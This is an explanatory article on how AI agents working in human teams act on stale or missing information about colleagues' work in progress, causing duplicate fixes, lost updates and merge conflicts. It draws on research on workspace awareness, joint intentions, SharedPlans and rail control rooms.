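# How AI Agents in Human Teams Lose Track of Work in Progress, and What They Should Check Before Writing

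## What it means for an agent to misread work in progress

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act in software, such as by editing a file or filing a ticket, with some independence from the person who started it. The field has no agreed wording, but this definition is close to the one in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Many agents now act in team systems, meaning software where several people keep shared work, such as a ticket tracker, document, chat, code repository or database. The clearest figures on this activity are for code. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) cites a report by the code-hosting company GitHub that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. A pull request is a proposal to merge code changes from one branch (a separate line of work on the same code) into another,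 with a place for colleagues to discuss and review them first (GitHub, *About pull requests*).

All these systems have a shared work state, meaning what is currently true of the team's work, including its contents, who is doing what, what the team has decided, and what is unfinished or on hold. An agent misreads work in progress when it acts on an incomplete or outdated picture of that state, or when it has the right facts but fails to apply them. It may then repeat, overwrite, or contradict work that a colleague has begun. People make these mistakes with one another too, but agents take in information differently.

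### How an agent reads and writes

*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent as a language model in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the task seems complete. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, its coding agent, describes the same loop as gathering context, taking action and verifying results. "Context" here means the text the model works from at each step: the instructions, the conversation so far, the contents of files the agent has opened and the output of commands it has run.

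Whatever an agent reads enters its context as a copy, which does not change when the original does. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a value *x*, gets *v0*, and treats *x* as *v0* at every later step, even after someone has changed it to *v1*. Only a second reading, or a message from the surrounding software, corrects the copy. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives an exact definition. Let *oᵢ* be what the agent received when it read some resource *R* at step *i*. At a later step *j*, that observation is stale if it is still in the context and *oᵢ* ≠ *readⱼ(R)*, meaning that reading *R* again would now return something different. A stale read is therefore information that was correct when the agent read it and has since changed.

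How much can change between an agent's reading a file and writing to it depends on how long the agent works. In Anthropic's Claude Code data from late 2025 and early 2026, the median turn, from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile peaked at over 45 minutes. Lyu and colleagues describe agents that run for hours or even days. What an agent has read can also be older than the current turn, because a user can reopen yesterday's session with yesterday's file contents still in the conversation.

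Products handle this differently. Claude Code adds a note to the context when a file that the agent read earlier changes on disk. That helps with local files, but a colleague's edit on another laptop doesn't change the file on that disk. GitHub says that its own agent, Copilot, receives a ticket's title, description and existing comments when someone assigns it the ticket, but isn't aware of comments added later. GitHub tells users to put later information on the agent's pull request instead, which works only for colleagues who know the rule.

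### A ticket about failing exports

Suppose a product's data exports start failing for its largest customers, and someone files a ticket. A colleague starts on it in the morning and says so in the team chat, but doesn't update the ticket. Her branch exists only on her laptop. Later, an agent picks up the same ticket. It has access to the tracker, the code and the team's design document, but not to the chat. It works in a worktree, a separate working copy of the repository, where others can't see its edits until someone merges them.

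| Time | What happens | What the agent's context holds |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The colleague begins a fix on her unpublished branch and writes "taking the export bug" in chat | Nothing yet |
| 10:00 | The agent reads the ticket and the design document | Ticket open and unassigned; document gives a 30-second limit for exports |
| 10:15 | The colleague changes the limit in the document to 120 seconds | The same as at 10:00 |
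| 10:30 | The agent opens a pull request with its own fix, adds a paragraph to its copy of the document and saves the whole document | The same, plus its own changes |

The team now has two fixes for one bug, and somebody will have to compare them and throw one away. The design document also gives a limit of 30 seconds again, because the agent saved the 10:00 text over the colleague's 10:15 edit. The lost edit is the worse problem, because only someone who remembers making it will notice that it is gone, while the duplicate pull request at least shows up in a list.

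The agent's reasoning may have been faultless given what it had read. Lyu and colleagues measured such a case with two agents on a live cluster of servers. An update had put a bad version of the software on three services, and agent A had to find and repair them. Agent B had to prepare a trial copy of one of the services, using the version that service was running. A listed the services before the trial copy existed. B read the bad version at 4.5 seconds and created the copy at 6.1 seconds. A repaired the three services on its list at 8.2 seconds. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still had the bad version, and the next release would send it live traffic. If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would have ended up with the good version.

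### Duplicates, lost updates and conflicts

Duplicate work is two parties doing the same task without knowing it. The two results need not look alike:

```
colleague's branch:  for batch in read_in_batches(rows): write(batch)
agent's branch:      for part in split(rows, 1000): write(part)
```

*What Could Possibly Go Wrong* (2024), a catalogue of undesirable patterns in software teams, includes several developers independently building the same feature. *ConE* (2021) describes a tool that warns developers about overlapping changes. In one example, the tool warned one developer about another's open pull request, and the two discovered that they had been working on the same item. The developer who received the warning blamed poor communication and planning, abandoned the duplicate and moved several changes into the other pull request. In another case, the tool flagged overlapping work by people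 in different countries and different parts of the company, whose only common manager was the chief executive.

A lost update is a change that disappears because someone who had not seen it wrote over it. Nielsen and LaLiberte (1999), in *Editing the Web*, illustrate it with two editors of one web document. Ron and Shirley both open it, Ron saves his edits, then Shirley saves hers, and Ron's are gone. In the export example the document passes through these two states:

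```
10:15, colleague saves:  Exports stop after 120 seconds.
10:30, agent saves:      Exports stop after 30 seconds.
```

Writes that replace existing content are dangerous because they can erase a teammate's work. Adding a comment to a ticket cannot erase anyone's text, but an agent can still post the same comment twice or contradict a decision.

Code repositories usually guard against silent replacement by comparing versions when they merge them. *Merge-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models resolve merge conflicts, sets out the procedure. Two versions descend from a common ancestor, the base. The software combines edits to different parts of the base by itself, and where both versions edited the same part it reports a conflict for a person to settle. A textual conflict, then, is two changes to the same lines that software cannot combine automatically. If the base sets the limit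 at 30 seconds, these two changes produce one:

```
colleague's branch:  EXPORT_LIMIT_SECONDS = 120
agent's branch:      EXPORT_LIMIT_SECONDS = 60
```

A semantic conflict consists of two changes that combine cleanly as text but do not work together. Unlike a textual conflict, it does not show up at the merge.

```
colleague's branch:  def export(rows, file_type):   # file_type is now required
agent's branch:      export(monthly_rows)           # new call, written the old way
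```

If these lines are far enough apart, the merge succeeds and the new call fails. Santos de Jesus and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Semantic Conflicts using Static Analysis*, use a similar example for conflicts that a compiler catches, in languages that have one, but they are more worried about conflicts the compiler misses. In their main example, a method cleans up text by removing vague words. One developer adds a step that also removes repeated words. Another, unaware of this, changes the condition above it so that the whole block runs only when the text contains vague words. Each version does what its author wanted, but the merged program leaves the repeated word in "the the dog" because the text contains no vague words. *Automatic Detection and Resolution of Software Merge Conflicts* (2021) makes the same distinction between conflicts that stop compilation and those that appear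 only when the program runs.

Documents can have semantic conflicts too, but they have no compiler to catch them. If a colleague writes in one section that export files expire after seven days, and an agent writes in another that customers can download them for a month, both edits survive intact but the document contradicts itself.

### Four causes

The failures in the export example have four possible causes, though they all look like an agent that did not know what was going on. A remedy for one cause can be useless against another.

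**Nobody recorded the state.** The colleague wrote in chat that she was working on the bug, but not how she meant to fix it or which files she had changed. That information existed only on her laptop and in her head, so the agent could not have found it by reading. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a scientific team working with agents. People gathered around one screen and discussed what to ask the agent, but some of their disagreements and side decisions never reached the prompt or the written specification. The study covers two teams and its authors' own working environment, so it shows how such gaps arise but not how common they are. Unrecorded state leads to duplicate work and to semantic conflicts, including writes that contradict a decision made aloud. To prevent this, either people have to leave some record,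 for instance by claiming the ticket before they start, or the agent has to ask them.

**The record was somewhere the agent did not look.** This directly caused the duplicate fix. The chat message had been there since 9:00, but the agent read only the tracker, the code and the document. Checking the ticket again at 10:30 would not have helped, because it was still unassigned. In a machine-learning team that Lindley and colleagues studied, relevant context was spread over chat channels, slide decks, code repositories and personal notes, and nobody maintained a single authoritative version between meetings. Worktrees also hide work in progress. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which each agent has its own worktree and cannot interfere with the others, but incompatible edits and design choices build up unseen until the merge. This typically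 leads to duplicate work and both kinds of conflict. To prevent it, the agent has to search more widely, or the team has to put the record where the agent already looks.

**The state changed after the agent looked.** In the design document example, the agent read the right document correctly at 10:00, but its copy was stale by 10:30. Liu and colleagues showed the same problem in a small demonstration with an online shop. An agent read that orders of 100 or more qualified for free shipping, the researchers lowered the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change, and the agent then answered that an order of 60 did not qualify. Stale reads are the usual cause of lost updates, and they also cause textual and semantic conflicts. They can lead to duplicate work too, if a colleague takes a ticket just after the agent has found it free. The remedy is to read again immediately before writing,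 or to have the system refuse a write based on an old version (a version check). Neither would have alerted the agent to the chat message.

**The agent saw the state and did not act on it.** An agent that has access to the chat and retrieves the message "taking the export bug" at 10:00 may still write a fix. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) describes an AI collaborator that had ample information about a project but still interpreted a pilot test through features the prototype lacked, until its human partner pointed out that the demo had no cards. In the server case, agent A's closing check listed the new trial copy, but A judged it outside the task.

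Liu and colleagues had agents answer questions from a set of files. Before each run they replaced one or more of the facts needed for the answer with false ones, then restored the true text of an altered file just after the agent had read it. In one condition the agent also received a one-line alert that the file had changed. With the model GLM 5.2, agents that reread the file after the alert answered correctly in 17 of 18 cases, compared with 2 of 8 when the alert was visible but the agent did not reread. The agents themselves decided whether to reread, so the gap does not cleanly measure the effect of rereading, and the questions were general-knowledge puzzles, quite different from office work. Still, telling an agent that something had changed was not enough to ensure that it reread the file. This last cause, failing to act on available information, can lead to any of the failures, and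 supplying more information does little to fix it. The information has to be tied to an action, for example by a rule that the agent must stop when someone else has taken the ticket, or by software that blocks the write until the agent has reread the file.

A duplicate fix looks the same whichever cause produced it. To tell the causes apart, an investigator needs to know what the agent read, when it read it, and what the colleague had written down by then.

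Few kinds of evidence supply all of that. Research on human teams explains how people keep track of one another's work, but most of it predates agents joining those teams. Researchers can count large numbers of duplicates and conflicts from repository records, but those records seldom include what an agent had read beforehand. Experiments establish exactly when the change happened, but usually on small artificial tasks. Interviews and incident reports come from real workplaces but cover few cases. Trials of particular remedies, such as version checks and claims, test whether a check prevents a given failure and what overhead it adds.

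## Theories of what teammates must know about each other's work

Researchers studied versions of the export problem long before language models existed. Researchers in computer-supported cooperative work, a field that studies people who share software, asked how people notice what their colleagues are doing. Artificial intelligence researchers who wanted to build teams of programs asked what team members must believe, intend and tell one another before their separate actions count as teamwork.

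### Awareness as context for one's own work

Dourish and Bellotti (1992), in *Awareness and Coordination in Shared Workspaces*, define awareness as an understanding of other people's activities that "provides a context for your own activity". This understanding includes the content of colleagues' work and its character, which is the kind of work it is and its significance to the group. Knowing the character of each other's work helps people divide up tasks and avoid doing one twice, while knowing the content lets them work closely together on the same passage.

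At 10:00, the agent in the export example had the content of the ticket, the code and the design document. It had no information about the character of anyone's current work, so it could not tell that a colleague had been working on a repair for an hour. On this account, knowing the character of colleagues' work is what prevents duplicate work.

Collaborative software of the time mostly relied on people to report what they were doing. Quilt, a system for writing documents together, gave co-authors annotations, built-in email and roles such as "reviewer". Dourish and Bellotti object to reports for three reasons. The person who writes one does the work while other people benefit, she has to guess what will be relevant to them, and the report arrives when she sends it, which may not be when anyone needs it. The 9:00 chat message had all three problems. The colleague gained nothing directly by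 writing it, she left out the files she was changing and the 30-second limit, and the agent that needed it an hour later looked elsewhere. Roles make a colleague's behaviour more predictable, but they do so by restricting what she may do, and real groups swap roles as they work.

Dourish and Bellotti favour an alternative called shared feedback, in which the software collects signs of each person's activity as a by-product of the work and displays them in the shared workspace. Their evidence comes from ShrEdit, an editor that let several people type in one document at once. Groups of three designers, in separate places with an audio or video link, had 90 minutes to design an unstaffed post office. ShrEdit assigned no roles and required no reports, yet the designers moved easily between working alone and working together. One group gave each member a window that everyone could read but only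 that member typed in.

The analysis covers recordings of four groups, with no comparison group using a system like Quilt. The designers also talked a great deal. They warned each other about changes that affected someone else's text, and when they lost track of a colleague, they asked. The study therefore shows that people can coordinate without formal reports when they can talk and see each other's typing, but it can't show how much seeing the typing helped by itself.

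Shared feedback can also serve people who work at different times. Dourish and Bellotti give the example of change bars, marks in the margin beside altered text, which could also show who made each change and what kind of change it was. The colleague's unpublished branch left no such marks. If she had published it at 9:05, and the tracker automatically listed any branch whose name contained the ticket number, the agent would have found her work at 10:00 without her reporting anything.

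### Who, what, where, when and how

In *A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware*, Gutwin and Greenberg (2001) define workspace awareness as a current understanding of what another person is doing in a shared workspace, and they break it down into questions. Someone could know every word of a document and still lack this awareness, because it covers the people working on the document as well as its contents.

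Here are their questions, some about the present and some about the past, with the answers available to the agent at 10:00.

| Question | What it covers | What the agent had at 10:00 | What was true at 10:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who? | Who is present, and who is doing what | An unassigned ticket | A colleague had been working for an hour |
| What? | Current action, its purpose, the object of the work | Nothing | She was writing a fix for the same bug |
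| Where? | Where a person is working and looking, what she can see and change | Nothing | She was working in a branch on her laptop |
| How? (past) | How an operation happened, how an object reached its present state | The published code and document | Her changes so far existed only on the laptop |
| When? (past) | When events happened | Nothing about her work | She had started at 9:00 |

The framework also covers who was present earlier, where they had been and what they had been doing. The agent learned about the workspace but nothing about the person in it.

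Gutwin and Greenberg distinguish, under "where", between a person's view, which is what she can see, and her reach, which is what she can change. They observe that reach sometimes exceeds view. The agent's reach exceeded its view at 10:30, when it could replace the whole design document but could see only the text from 10:00.

People keep track of each other's work in three ways. First, they watch and listen to each other work, which Gutwin and Greenberg call consequential communication because the information is a side effect of the activity. In a study of flight crews that they cite, pilots spent over 60% of their time looking across at their partner's display while the partner was operating it. Second, people watch the objects that others are changing, which is called feedthrough. In the Calgary air traffic control centre, the departures controller could not follow everything the arrivals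 controller did, but could see an aircraft's status change from "approaching" to "landed" and infer the rest. The third way is intentional communication through speech and gesture, including remarks that bystanders overhear and the running commentary that London Underground controllers gave as they worked.

An agent can't watch a colleague type or overhear her. It gets feedthrough only from objects in places it can open, and messages only from channels it reads. A person also picks up much of this at the edge of her attention, with almost no effort, but an agent has only what a person, a tool call or the surrounding software puts into its context. Even when a display takes the colleague no effort, somebody still has to arrange for the agent to look at it.

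Gutwin and Greenberg's framework is meant for groups of two to five people working at the same time on something like a shared whiteboard. Applying their questions to an agent that reads at 10:00 and writes at 10:30 goes beyond that scope. They also advise designers against supporting every element equally. For example, if each person always works in a fixed area, the software doesn't need to keep showing where everyone is. By the same reasoning, an agent that is the only party allowed to edit a file has little reason to check who else is in it.

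### Perception, comprehension and projection

Research on situation awareness began with military pilots, who face more information than they can absorb. Mica Endsley's 1995 definition, as Gutwin and Greenberg set it out, has three levels. A person must perceive the relevant elements of the environment, comprehend what they mean for the task, and project their state in the near future.

The agent's 10:00 read involved failures of perception, comprehension and projection. The agent did not see the chat message. It saw the word "unassigned" but took it to mean that nobody was working on the bug, which is a comprehension failure if people on this team rarely assign tickets to themselves. The projection failure was that it saved the document at 10:30 based on the 10:00 text, as though nobody would edit the document in between. Access to chat would fix the perception failure, and a note saying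 "people here claim bugs in chat" would help with comprehension. To avoid the projection failure, the agent would have to reread the document before saving.

Gutwin and Greenberg leave the future out of their framework because beliefs about it require inference, and designers can hardly display what has not happened. They concentrate on perception and comprehension, which software can hinder. Projection deserves more weight for an agent that works for half an hour between reading and writing, though a crude projection can be enough. The agent only needed to expect that a document with several editors might change, not that the limit would become 120 seconds.

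They also borrow the psychologist Ulric Neisser's perception-action cycle, a model of how awareness stays current. People decide where to look based on what they know, and what they find changes what they know. The cycle can also preserve a mistake. Once the agent had concluded that nobody was working on the ticket, it had no reason to look for anyone, so it never saw the message that would have corrected it.

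### Schmidt's objection

Some researchers don't accept that awareness is something a person has more or less of. Schmidt and Randall write in their *Preface to the Special Issue on 'Reconsidering "Awareness" in CSCW'* (2016) that after some thirty years researchers were nowhere near a consensus on what the term means. Kjeld Schmidt had complained in *The Problem with 'Awareness'* (2002) that authors often didn't say what people were aware of. AcaWiki's summary of that article quotes the question he wanted them to answer, "awareness of what?"

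Schmidt and Randall take as their baseline a usage in which "awareness" refers to "the skillful ways in which competent workers" keep their own activity in line with what is going on around them, without breaking off to ask or instruct each other. Awareness differs from conversation and from following a procedure such as a production schedule, though both depend on it. Schmidt called the two sides of this skill displaying and monitoring. One worker makes her progress visible in a way that suits the people nearby, and they know what to watch for.

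However skilled an agent is, it cannot read a message in a channel it cannot open. If the team copied every chat message into the agent's context, the agent would see "taking the export bug" at 10:00, and that could well be enough to stop the duplicate fix. This partly answers the objection that awareness is a practice, so more data does not by itself make an agent more aware.

The case for knowing about teammates' work is stronger when the record is large or ambiguous. A team's chat might contain "I'll look at exports after the release" from three weeks ago and "someone should really fix this" from yesterday. A colleague would know whether the promise still stands, perhaps because she knows its author has since gone on leave. An agent with the same messages has to work out which of them matter now.

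Evidence from teams that gave agents a great deal of material supports this part of the objection. Lindley and colleagues kept their goals, specifications and 186 meeting transcripts in a shared repository for agents to use. Agents consulted the written goals first, but the team often didn't update these as its thinking changed, and the volume of material made it hard to tell what an agent was working from. Lindley and colleagues also cite a finding by Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) that context files, which give agents standing background on a project, raised running costs without generally improving success. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, agents that received an alert about a changed file but did not reread it mostly answered wrongly. These findings don't separate the effect of an agent's skill from the effect of the data it has, but they suggest that once an agent can access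 the relevant record, adding more material helps little unless the agent also checks what is current and acts on it.

A team can write down part of the skill as a rule, such as "search the chat for the ticket number before starting". Under Schmidt's distinction, that rule would be a procedure, and it covers only the situations its author thought of. The objection also applies to the colleague. She announced her work in chat because the people who might otherwise have taken the bug read chat. Her display suited the audience she knew about, which did not include the agent.

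### Joint intentions

Teammates with perfect awareness of each other's work would still have to decide what to do with it. Cohen and Levesque (1991) begin *Teamwork* by contrasting ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers who agree to travel somewhere together are a team, while drivers in ordinary traffic are not, even though they act at the same time and are coordinated by signs and rules.

The formal theory appeared a year earlier. In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) imagine two drivers, A and B, with A leading until B knows the way home. Each intends to do his part for as long as the other does, and both know this. They show that this isn't enough to keep the drivers together. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he must give up his intention to lead B there, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding away. Even if both drivers are considerate,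 A may drive on when B pulls over with engine trouble, because he may conclude that B now knows the way.

What is missing is a commitment about information. The theory replaces the ordinary goal with a "weak goal". If *p* is the thing the team wants to bring about, a member *x* has a weak goal towards a teammate *y* when one of these holds:

```
x does not believe p is true, and wants it to become true
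x believes p is true, and wants x and y to mutually believe so
x believes p can never be true, and wants x and y to mutually believe so
```

Two members mutually believe something when both believe it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. They are jointly committed to *p* when they mutually believe that *p* is not yet true and that both want it. They must also mutually believe that each has the weak goal, and keep believing this until they mutually believe that *p* is achieved, that it is impossible, or that *q*, their reason for wanting it, no longer holds.

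Levesque and colleagues derive a duty to communicate from these definitions. When a member privately discovers that the goal is achieved or impossible, she stops pursuing it, and her commitment to the goal becomes a commitment to make its status known. The 1990 definition includes the goal's irrelevance only among the conditions that release the team. A later restatement by the computer scientist Milind Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, extends the duty to a member who privately finds that the goal no longer matters.

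Levesque and colleagues argue that it is rational for a member to keep working even when she suspects that her partner has found a reason to stop. She knows that her partner is committed to telling her if the work is futile, and the joint effort would collapse if everyone quit at the first doubt.

Suppose the colleague and the agent were jointly committed to making exports work for the largest customers. If she merged a working fix at 11:00, she would have to tell the agent. If the agent found that the fault lay in an outside storage service, beyond the reach of any change to the team's code, it would have to tell her. If the company withdrew the export feature, whichever of them learned of it first would owe the other a message. (The theory is framed in terms of belief and desire, but for a language model it is enough to read "believes" as "has in its context and acts on".)

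In the example, though, they had no joint commitment. She didn't know that an agent would pick up the ticket, and the agent had no record of her, so they could have no mutual beliefs about the bug. They were acting separately, like drivers in traffic, and by this theory neither had failed the other when the second fix appeared at 10:30. The duty also concerns how a goal ends. An "I have started" message would have prevented the duplicate, but the definition of a weak goal does not require one.

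Mutual belief is hard to achieve when parties read their messages at different times. In *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) give an example of what can naturally count as joint behaviour without it. They propose weaker variants and show that one of them, "action-stamped" common belief, is in a sense both necessary and sufficient for joint behaviour. This weaker condition makes the theory easier to apply to a team whose members never look at the tracker at the same time. The export example still doesn't meet it, because one party had no belief of any kind about the other.

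### SharedPlans

A theory of how a team divides its work comes closer to the missing "I have started". Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, describe two people, Kate and Dan, who agree to make dinner. Kate will make the appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make dessert together. For this to be a collaborative plan, the group needs three things:

- mutual belief in a recipe, meaning a set of steps that would accomplish the whole, even if parts are still missing;
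- an intention in each member that the whole should succeed, and that the others should succeed at their steps;
- a plan for each step, held by one member or by a subgroup.

Most plans are partial while the work is going on. Kate may have settled on mushroom puffs without choosing a recipe, or the two may not have decided who will do a particular step. When nobody has taken on a step, the members' intention that the dinner should succeed gives them reason to volunteer or to ask someone else to do it. On this view, a ticket is a step, and its assignee field records who has taken it on. In the export example, the colleague had taken on a step but the record didn't show it, and the agent volunteered for it in good faith.

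The theory also limits how much teammates have to know. Kate needs to know that Dan is making lasagna, but not how he makes it. She also needs to avoid conflicts between their plans, since they can't both use one pan at once. If either of them detects a possible conflict, they should talk. So an agent would need to know that someone was fixing the exports and which shared things the fix affected, but it wouldn't need to read every line of the fix.

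SharedPlans requires the parties to consider possible conflicts when they choose how to do a step, but it doesn't explain how an agent would recognise one. Everybody in a kitchen can see the pan they share, but nothing marked the 30-second export limit as a shared resource. In the semantic conflicts described earlier, the shared resource is often an unstated assumption in the code.

Grosz and Kraus conclude that the capacity to collaborate "cannot be patched on" and must be designed into a system from the start. Daily use of coding agents tests that claim, because teams have mostly added them to trackers and repositories designed for people.

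### When a message is worth its cost

A duty to keep teammates informed could overload them with messages. Joint intentions theory does not specify a precise policy for when to communicate, according to *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011), which contrasts two ways of deciding. Nicholas Jennings built agents that announce that a joint goal has been achieved as soon as they believe it has, while Tambe built a system that first weighs whether the message is worth sending.

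Tambe developed STEAM after simulated helicopter pilots kept failing as teams. In demonstrations in 1995 and 1996, a commander flew home and left his company at the battle position. Another company waited indefinitely for a report from a scout that had crashed into a hillside. One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle and told nobody, so the others planned a long detour around a threat that no longer existed. Tambe first patched such failures one at a time, but new ones kept appearing, so he gave the pilots a general model of teamwork based on joint intentions.

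The model includes a rule for deciding whether to tell the team some fact that ends a joint activity. Let *B* be the team's benefit from ending it properly, *C*c the cost of the message, τ the probability that the teammates don't already know the fact, and *C*mt the cost of the miscoordination that follows if they don't. The expected values are:

```
send:         B − Cc
stay silent:  B − τ × Cmt
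```

Sending is better when silence would cost more on average than the message:

```
τ × Cmt > Cc
```

Tambe's pilots announced enemy tanks even though their teammates would probably have seen them, because the consequences would be serious if they hadn't. The pilots did not announce that they had reached a waypoint in clear weather, because their teammates could probably see it and little would go wrong if they couldn't.

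STEAM itself used only the values low, medium and high, but the same rule can be applied with invented numbers to the colleague's decision at 9:00. She has just written in chat and is deciding whether to update the ticket as well. Suppose updating takes 2 minutes and a duplicate fix would waste 120 minutes. If she estimates a 1% chance that the next person to open the ticket has missed her message, the expected loss from not updating is 0.01 × 120 = 1.2 minutes, so she is right to skip the update. If there is a 25% chance that an agent without access to chat will take the ticket, the expected loss is 30 minutes and she should update it. The break-even probability is 2 ÷ 120, or about 1.7%.

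So the rule can be sound even when the estimate of τ is badly wrong. STEAM estimated τ by assuming that teammates have the same senses, so whatever one pilot could see, others in the same place could see too. People in one chat channel can make roughly the same assumption about each other, but it fails if one member of the team cannot open the channel.

Tambe also counts burdens and benefits for the team as a whole. Dourish and Bellotti's first objection was that the person who reports does the work while others benefit. In the example, the colleague spends the 2 minutes, while some of the 120 may be an agent's, so she may not update the ticket even when the inequality holds. A program follows whatever rule its designer gives it, so getting an agent to report reliably may be easier than getting a busy person to do so.

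A second version of the rule deals with doubtful news. Let δ be the probability that the fact really does end the joint activity, and *C*n the nuisance of a false alarm. The team member should then send the message when:

```
δ × τ × Cmt > Cc + (1 − δ) × Cn
```

Suppose the agent and the colleague are now working together, and the agent suspects that the outside storage service is at fault, which would make her fix pointless. Suppose also that τ is 0.9, a false alarm wastes 20 minutes of her time, and the other costs are as before. If the agent is 10% sure, the left side is 10.8 and the right side is 20, so it should not tell her to stop. If it is 50% sure, the left side is 54 and the right side is 12, so it should. When confidence is low, STEAM has a milder message that reports a threat to the activity without calling it off. This message brings less benefit but has no nuisance cost. On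 a ticket, it might read "the storage service may be the cause, worth checking before you go further".

STEAM also attaches details that a teammate needs for the next step. A pilot who calls off the planned route because of a tank includes the tank's position, which the others need to get away. If the colleague had reported her progress this way, she would have mentioned that the limit was about to become 120 seconds.

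### Extending the theories to language-model agents

Tambe's pilots had their possible team activities written in advance. Language-model agents are harder to predict, and two papers from 2026 examine whether the older theories still apply to them. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the team version of Endsley's three levels, in which members' perceptions, interpretations and expectations need to match well enough for them to act together. The theory assumes that repeated interaction brings these closer, as members notice and correct discrepancies.

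Lou and colleagues doubt that this holds for agents, for three reasons. An agent may revise its plan midway, so a person can't know its course from the start. Its reports can be fluent without resting on good evidence. And the agent may change between one occasion and the next because of a model update, a new tool or a different memory, so someone who learned last month how it handles tickets may now predict its behaviour wrongly. More exchanges could then widen the gap between the person's understanding and the agent's. For instance, if the agent's summary of a discussion misstates the export limit and each later conversation starts from that summary, each one reinforces the mistake.

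The paper is conceptual, considers one person and one agent, and reports no new observations of teams at work, but it does treat the problem as two-sided. Most of the export example concerns what the agent didn't know about the colleague, but at 10:15 the colleague was editing a document that an agent was about to overwrite, and she had no way to predict that.

Lindley and colleagues draw on both older traditions, citing Dourish and Bellotti on the effort that awareness takes, and the joint-intentions and SharedPlans work on the commitments that plans involve. They mainly argue that shared access to information does not guarantee a shared basis for action, because a record can stay the same while its significance changes. They propose that people and agents track a record's status as well as its content. Status includes whether a goal is current or historical, whether later work has upheld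 or superseded a plan, and whether the people concerned accept it. The answers depend on when someone asks and who they are. For example, the design document's 30-second limit was current when the agent read it at 10:00 but had been superseded by the time the agent wrote it back at 10:30.

Checking the status of everything before every step would take more effort than it saved. Lindley and colleagues suggest concentrating on "consequential moments", when an action depends on a record of uncertain status and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. Overwriting the whole design document was such a moment. Opening the pull request was less consequential because a colleague could close it, although the time spent on the duplicate fix was already lost. For duplicate work, the consequential moment comes earlier, when the agent commits to the ticket.

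One of the teams Lindley and colleagues studied also had a practice that resembles the SharedPlans requirement of an agreed recipe. Before an analysis, the agent asked structured questions one at a time and the researchers answered them together. One question drew three different answers from three people, a disagreement that might otherwise have stayed hidden until someone acted on it. Agents may not do this unprompted. Lindley and colleagues cite Shaikh and colleagues (2024), who found that language models took fewer steps than people to establish mutual understanding and seemed to presume it instead. Nobody has yet applied the framework to a new team to test whether it prevents problems.

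### What the theories predict

Awareness research explains how people notice each other's work, and theories of joint action describe what teammates owe each other. Each covers a weakness in the other. People get little reward for the effort of reporting their work, but a joint commitment gives them a reason to do it anyway. Theories of joint action assume that teammates can find out the status of the goal and get messages to each other, which depends on the tools and habits that awareness researchers study.

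Awareness theory predicts that teammates will often duplicate work that leaves no trace where others look, as with unpublished branches and separate worktrees. Duplication should become rarer when the software shows who is working on what, even if nobody reports more. The commitment theories attribute duplication to steps that nobody has visibly taken on and to members who finish or abandon something without telling the rest. They predict less duplication when people and agents explicitly take on tasks and announce the outcome, even if neither can see the other's work in progress.

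To avoid clashes, teammates most need to know the content of each other's work. Two parties who each know that the other is "on exports" may still give the limit different values, so a display of names and tasks should reduce duplicates more than conflicts. SharedPlans implies that clashes should concentrate where two plans use the same resource and neither party recognises it as shared. An update can be lost even when both parties agree on the plan. The agent and the colleague could have divided the work perfectly and still lost her edit, because the agent saved an old copy.

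The predictions differ most clearly when an agent can see a claim but has no rule about respecting it. If ignorance is the main cause of duplicates, giving the agent access to the chat should remove most of them. If the main cause is the lack of a commitment, the agent will read "taking the export bug" and write its own fix anyway. In the reverse case, an agent always stops when it finds a claim but cannot open the channel where people post them. Its rule would not help the team in the export example, because the agent would never see the claim.

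The theories do not predict how often these failures happen. The convoy argument, for example, holds whether drivers lose each other on one trip in ten or one in ten thousand. In the STEAM inequality, τ is how often a teammate has missed the relevant message, and its value can come only from observing a particular team with particular tools. Measuring the harm done by a duplicate or a lost edit also requires observing real work.

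## How human teams keep track of work in progress

### Two people at one console

Around 1990, Christian Heath and Paul Luff studied how staff in London Underground control rooms kept up with each other's work. They recorded audio and video in the Bakerloo Line control room, watched the staff and interviewed them, according to AcaWiki's summary of their 1991 paper on the research, *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design*. *Collaboration and control* (Heath and Luff, 1992) took up the suggestion that software for group work was failing because its designers knew too little about ordinary working practice.

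The line controller keeps trains to a paper timetable and manages the gaps between them. The divisional information assistant sits at the same console and makes announcements to passengers. Both face a fixed diagram of the line with lights that show where the trains are. When the controller changes a train's route, the assistant announces the change, although the two have hardly spoken, according to a summary of the study by the University of St Andrews.

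*Technology and social interaction* (Heath, Knoblauch and Luff, 2000) describes how rail control staff keep track of each other's work when they have little time to speak. After a report of a suspect package, for example, they may have to evacuate passengers, close a section of line and reschedule trains and crews. Each person is busy with a different part of this, but they all need compatible pictures of what is happening. They overhear each other's calls and work out the rest. They also make themselves easy to overhear. A controller on the radio to a driver will say certain words so that colleagues catch them, and a controller rewriting the timetable talks through the changes aloud.

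Staff also corrected each other this way. In one case, a controller on the phone had not noticed a crisis on the line. The assistant glanced rapidly between the line diagram and a monitor, which could catch the controller's eye without interrupting the call or taking over the controller's job.

Very little of this leaves a record. The St Andrews summary notes that the teamwork "has no explicit representation", although its results appear in the timetable and on the displays. Software connected to both could detect that a train's schedule had changed, but it would miss the glance, the muttered numbers or the stare at one part of the diagram, so it could not tell that the controller was halfway through deciding on another change. A recording of the radio calls would preserve the words, but not who in the room had overheard them.

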